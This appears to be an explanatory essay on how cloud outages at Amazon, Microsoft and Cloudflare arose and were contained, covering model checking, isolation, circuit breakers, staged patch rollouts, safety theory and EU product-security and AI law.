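
A small model of the race between Amazon's two Enactors has five steps. The slow Enactor checks that its plan is newer than the one in use, then installs it. The fast one checks, installs and then deletes old plans. The main record must never be empty. Each Enactor's own steps stay in sequence, so the five steps can occur in ten different orders. Two of these reproduce the 2025 failure, in which the slow Enactor installs its outdated plan just before the fast one deletes old plans.

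An ordinary test would rarely produce those two orders, but a model checker tries all ten. It can also test a repair. If each Enactor checks and installs in one indivisible step, only three orders are possible and none empties the record.

The result covers only what the engineer modelled. If the engineer leaves the clean-up out of the model of the original design, six orders remain and all of them pass, although the real system still contains the race. Engineers have to leave things out because the number of orders grows quickly. Three programs with three steps each can already run in 1,680 different orders.

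Amazon had used formal methods for years before its 2025 outage. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) describes how models exposed serious design errors that reviews and tests had missed, including some in DynamoDB. These models did not address failures like EC2's congestive collapse in 2025, in which repeated requests keep a system slow even though its logic is correct.

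An engineer can model the limits on an AI agent's tools without listing every step the agent might take. Suppose the agent can read a live database but can write only to a copy. The engineer can model the agent as free to take any action within those limits, in any order. If the live data remain intact in every case, the engineer doesn't need to predict what the agent will do. This result applies to the real system only if its tools enforce the limits.

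### Keeping a fault small

Dividing servers into isolated groups prevents a failure in one group from adding load to the others. The invented gateway used to illustrate Microsoft's outage had 100 servers, 14 of them out of service. With 8,050 requests arriving each second, every working server exceeded the defect's limit of 90. The owner could have divided the gateway into four groups of 25, each with a quarter of the traffic. If all 14 out-of-service servers were in one group, its remaining 11 would receive 183 requests a second each and fail, but servers in the other groups would receive 81 each and keep working. If each group had lost three or four servers, all four groups would exceed the limit and fail, because they have the same defect.

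Isolation also prevents an overloaded group from using other groups' spare capacity. If the gateway used load shedding to stay within the limit, the undivided version would reject about 4 percent of requests. The divided version would reject about 13 percent if all the missing servers were in one group. The owner accepts more small disruptions in return for a lower chance of total failure.

When North American capacity ran out, Microsoft's real gateways did shift traffic to other regions, according to IBTimes UK. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that the company now plans smaller failure zones, separate portions of gateway capacity and a different response when Teams traffic has to move. Reuters' *Exclusive-Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* adds load shedding and faster recovery. Some of the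 work runs into 2027 and some has no date, according to 365Fanatic. Most of these repairs limit how far a failure spreads and would not find the next hidden defect, so Windows Central's expectation that completing them should prevent similar outages is optimistic.

#### Cloudflare's repairs

Cloudflare's programme is further along. In May 2026, the company announced that it had finished the work that would have prevented its two global outages of late 2025. Most internal configuration changes now reach the network gradually, and the system reverses them automatically if monitoring detects a problem. A program that receives an unreadable file keeps using the last good one. If it has no good file, it either lets traffic through with reduced functionality or blocks it, depending on which Cloudflare has judged safer for that service.

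Cloudflare has also begun running separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. Changes to Workers, which runs customers' own programs, reach non-paying customers first. A bad release should therefore affect only a small share of those customers before the system reverses it, although they bear more of the risk than paying customers do.

The claim about November is plausible because the bad file crashed the software as soon as it loaded, so a small first stage would have revealed the problem. But Cloudflare is assessing its own work, and it designed the repairs after the failure, so they would be expected to suit that particular failure.

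One of the repairs itself caused an outage. On 20 February 2026, Cloudflare introduced an automatic task to remove internet addresses that customers no longer wanted it to handle, which had been a risky manual job. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the task queried another program for the addresses awaiting removal but left a value blank. The other program treated this as a request for every address, and the task began deleting them all. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks of addresses, a quarter of those that customers had brought to Cloudflare, before an engineer stopped it. The incident lasted just over six hours.

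The task worked through the list gradually, which limited the damage. Cloudflare's tests had covered customers removing their own addresses, but not a program removing them without a customer's instruction.

#### Automatic pauses and limited permissions

After the February outage, Cloudflare planned a circuit breaker to stop changes that happen too quickly or too widely. It resembles the pause that steadied the E-mini market in 2010. The task withdrew an average of 22 blocks a minute, so a limit of 50 an hour would have stopped it within about three minutes.

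A pause can also do harm, as when share-trading firms withdrew separately and left the market short of buyers. A pause works best when it stops every program that is making the problem worse and leaves essential services running. Cloudflare's proposed breaker would block changes to addresses but keep delivering traffic.

Limits on permissions can prevent the harmful action from starting. If the February task had been able to remove only addresses for which a customer had filed a request, the mistaken list would have done no damage. The same limit would work against an AI agent that misunderstood its instructions or a stranger who gained control of the task. Limits are less useful for jobs that need broad permissions, such as repairing a whole network.

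### Releasing slowly or patching quickly

Releasing a security patch in stages gives engineers time to notice faults in it, but also leaves attackers more time to exploit the flaw it repairs. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes an outage that came from this conflict. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare hurried to protect its customers from a vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. A change to one of the company's security tools spread across its network within seconds and cut off 28 percent of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes.

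Jason Henderson, who runs Microsoft 365's core services, wrote in a memo that the company's most urgent security fixes should go "from detection to safe worldwide deployment in an hour". He acknowledged that Microsoft had not yet reached that speed and mentioned an urgent fix that had taken five to six days to reach all its servers. Reuters does not report that this was a security fix, so the two figures may describe different kinds of work. Microsoft has a separate target of resolving future outages worldwide within an hour.

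A hypothetical company has 10,000 servers with a vulnerability, and there is a 2 percent chance that the patch will crash every server that receives it. Releasing it everywhere at once would crash 200 servers on average. Trying it on 100 servers first would reduce the average to two, provided the crash appears during the trial. If a break-in does as much harm as a crash, the trial is worthwhile as long as attackers break into fewer than 198 servers during the delay.

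| Break-ins per hour | Longest worthwhile trial |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 days |
| 20 | 10 hours |
| 1,000 | 12 minutes |

The best delay therefore depends heavily on what attackers know. A company can test for days while a flaw is secret, but it may have only minutes once attack tools are circulating, which happened within hours of the PHP leak.

A one-hour rollout can still have stages. Running a patch on 1 percent of servers for ten minutes would show whether it crashes them immediately, as Cloudflare's bad file did, but would miss a fault that appears only at the daily traffic peak, unless the trial included the peak. Even a slow rollout is likely to miss rare combinations of conditions, as Microsoft's missed the one that caused its outage. If the necessary conditions occur at random once every 100 days on average, a two-week trial has a 13 percent chance of including them.

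Companies that release quickly therefore need a quick way to reverse a change. But reversing a security patch makes the servers vulnerable again, so engineers may need a second defence, such as a filter that blocks known attacks. That defence needs testing too, since Cloudflare's December outage began with a change to a protective tool. Releasing a security fix separately from other changes also helps, because less can go wrong in a smaller release.

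### Are such accidents inevitable?

Perrow claimed that some systems will eventually have accidents no one foresaw, but researchers who study *high-reliability organisations* are more optimistic that precautions like these can help. They examined aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other dangerous work with few accidents, and credited frequent training, backups for both people and equipment, and staff who can act on a problem without waiting for permission.

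Cloudflare has adopted some of these habits. On 7 April 2026, more than 200 of its staff practised using emergency routes into its systems, because earlier outages had disabled the tools they needed for repairs. The company built backup access to 18 key services.

A good record is harder to interpret. Charles Lamanna of Microsoft told colleagues that the component behind the November outage had experienced "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures", according to a memo seen by Reuters. The organisation may have handled these small failures well, but they may also have led its staff to expect that the next one would be small.

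Nancy Leveson, who also considers Perrow too pessimistic, treats safety as a control problem. Designers first write down what must never happen. They then ask who or what prevents it, what information that person or program has, and whether there is enough time to act. For Cloudflare's address task, the rule would be "never withdraw an address unless its customer asks". The only program enforcing the rule had the wrong list of requests, and nothing else checked the list. These questions could have exposed the weakness without anyone predicting the blank value that triggered it.

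Leveson's approach works best when somebody has authority over the whole system, as Cloudflare does over its own network. It is much harder to apply to two competing booksellers or a house full of products from different companies. Each owner controls only part of the system, and the owners may disagree about what must never happen.

Perrow's claim is difficult to test because it has no time limit. A system with a 1 percent chance of a major accident each year has a 63 percent chance of at least one in a century. If better design cuts the annual risk to 0.1 percent, the chance over a century falls to about 10 percent. Given enough time, an accident is almost certain in both cases, but the improvement is still large. Perrow is more convincing on the harm that added safeguards can do. A safety repair caused Cloudflare's February outage, and the counters that disconnected Virginia's data centres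 were there to protect them.

### What product-security law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for products that connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must assess the risks, sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and choose secure default settings. They must normally provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Most of these duties start in December 2027 under the law as adopted. Since September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours.

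The Act addresses some interactions. A manufacturer must consider the environment in which people will use the product, take care when choosing other companies' components and minimise harm to services on other devices and networks. If the maker of the lamp in the opening example had left it open to commands from anyone on the internet, the Act would give regulators grounds to intervene.

But the duties apply to each manufacturer's own product, and nobody has to test the particular collection in a customer's home. The family's lamp, heater and window could all comply and together still leave the house open to burglars. The Act is also mainly about security, so it barely covers chains of rules that cause trouble without an attacker. It excludes some products with their own safety rules, such as cars and medical devices, and generally does not cover cloud services that are not part of a product.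 Manufacturers must distribute security updates without delay, but the Act does not specify a staged rollout.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure to document their systems, monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. Sharma and Pursiainen add that human oversight may include built-in limits that the AI system cannot override. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028.

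International standards offer more detailed but mostly voluntary guidance. One of them, ISO/IEC TR 5469, covers the use of conventional safety equipment around AI-controlled machinery. For example, a simple thermostat could cut the power to a heater at 30 °C, whatever the household's AI assistant had decided. The AI Act would not have covered the fixed-rule relays and counters behind the Virginia disconnections, because it regulates AI systems, not automatic equipment in general.
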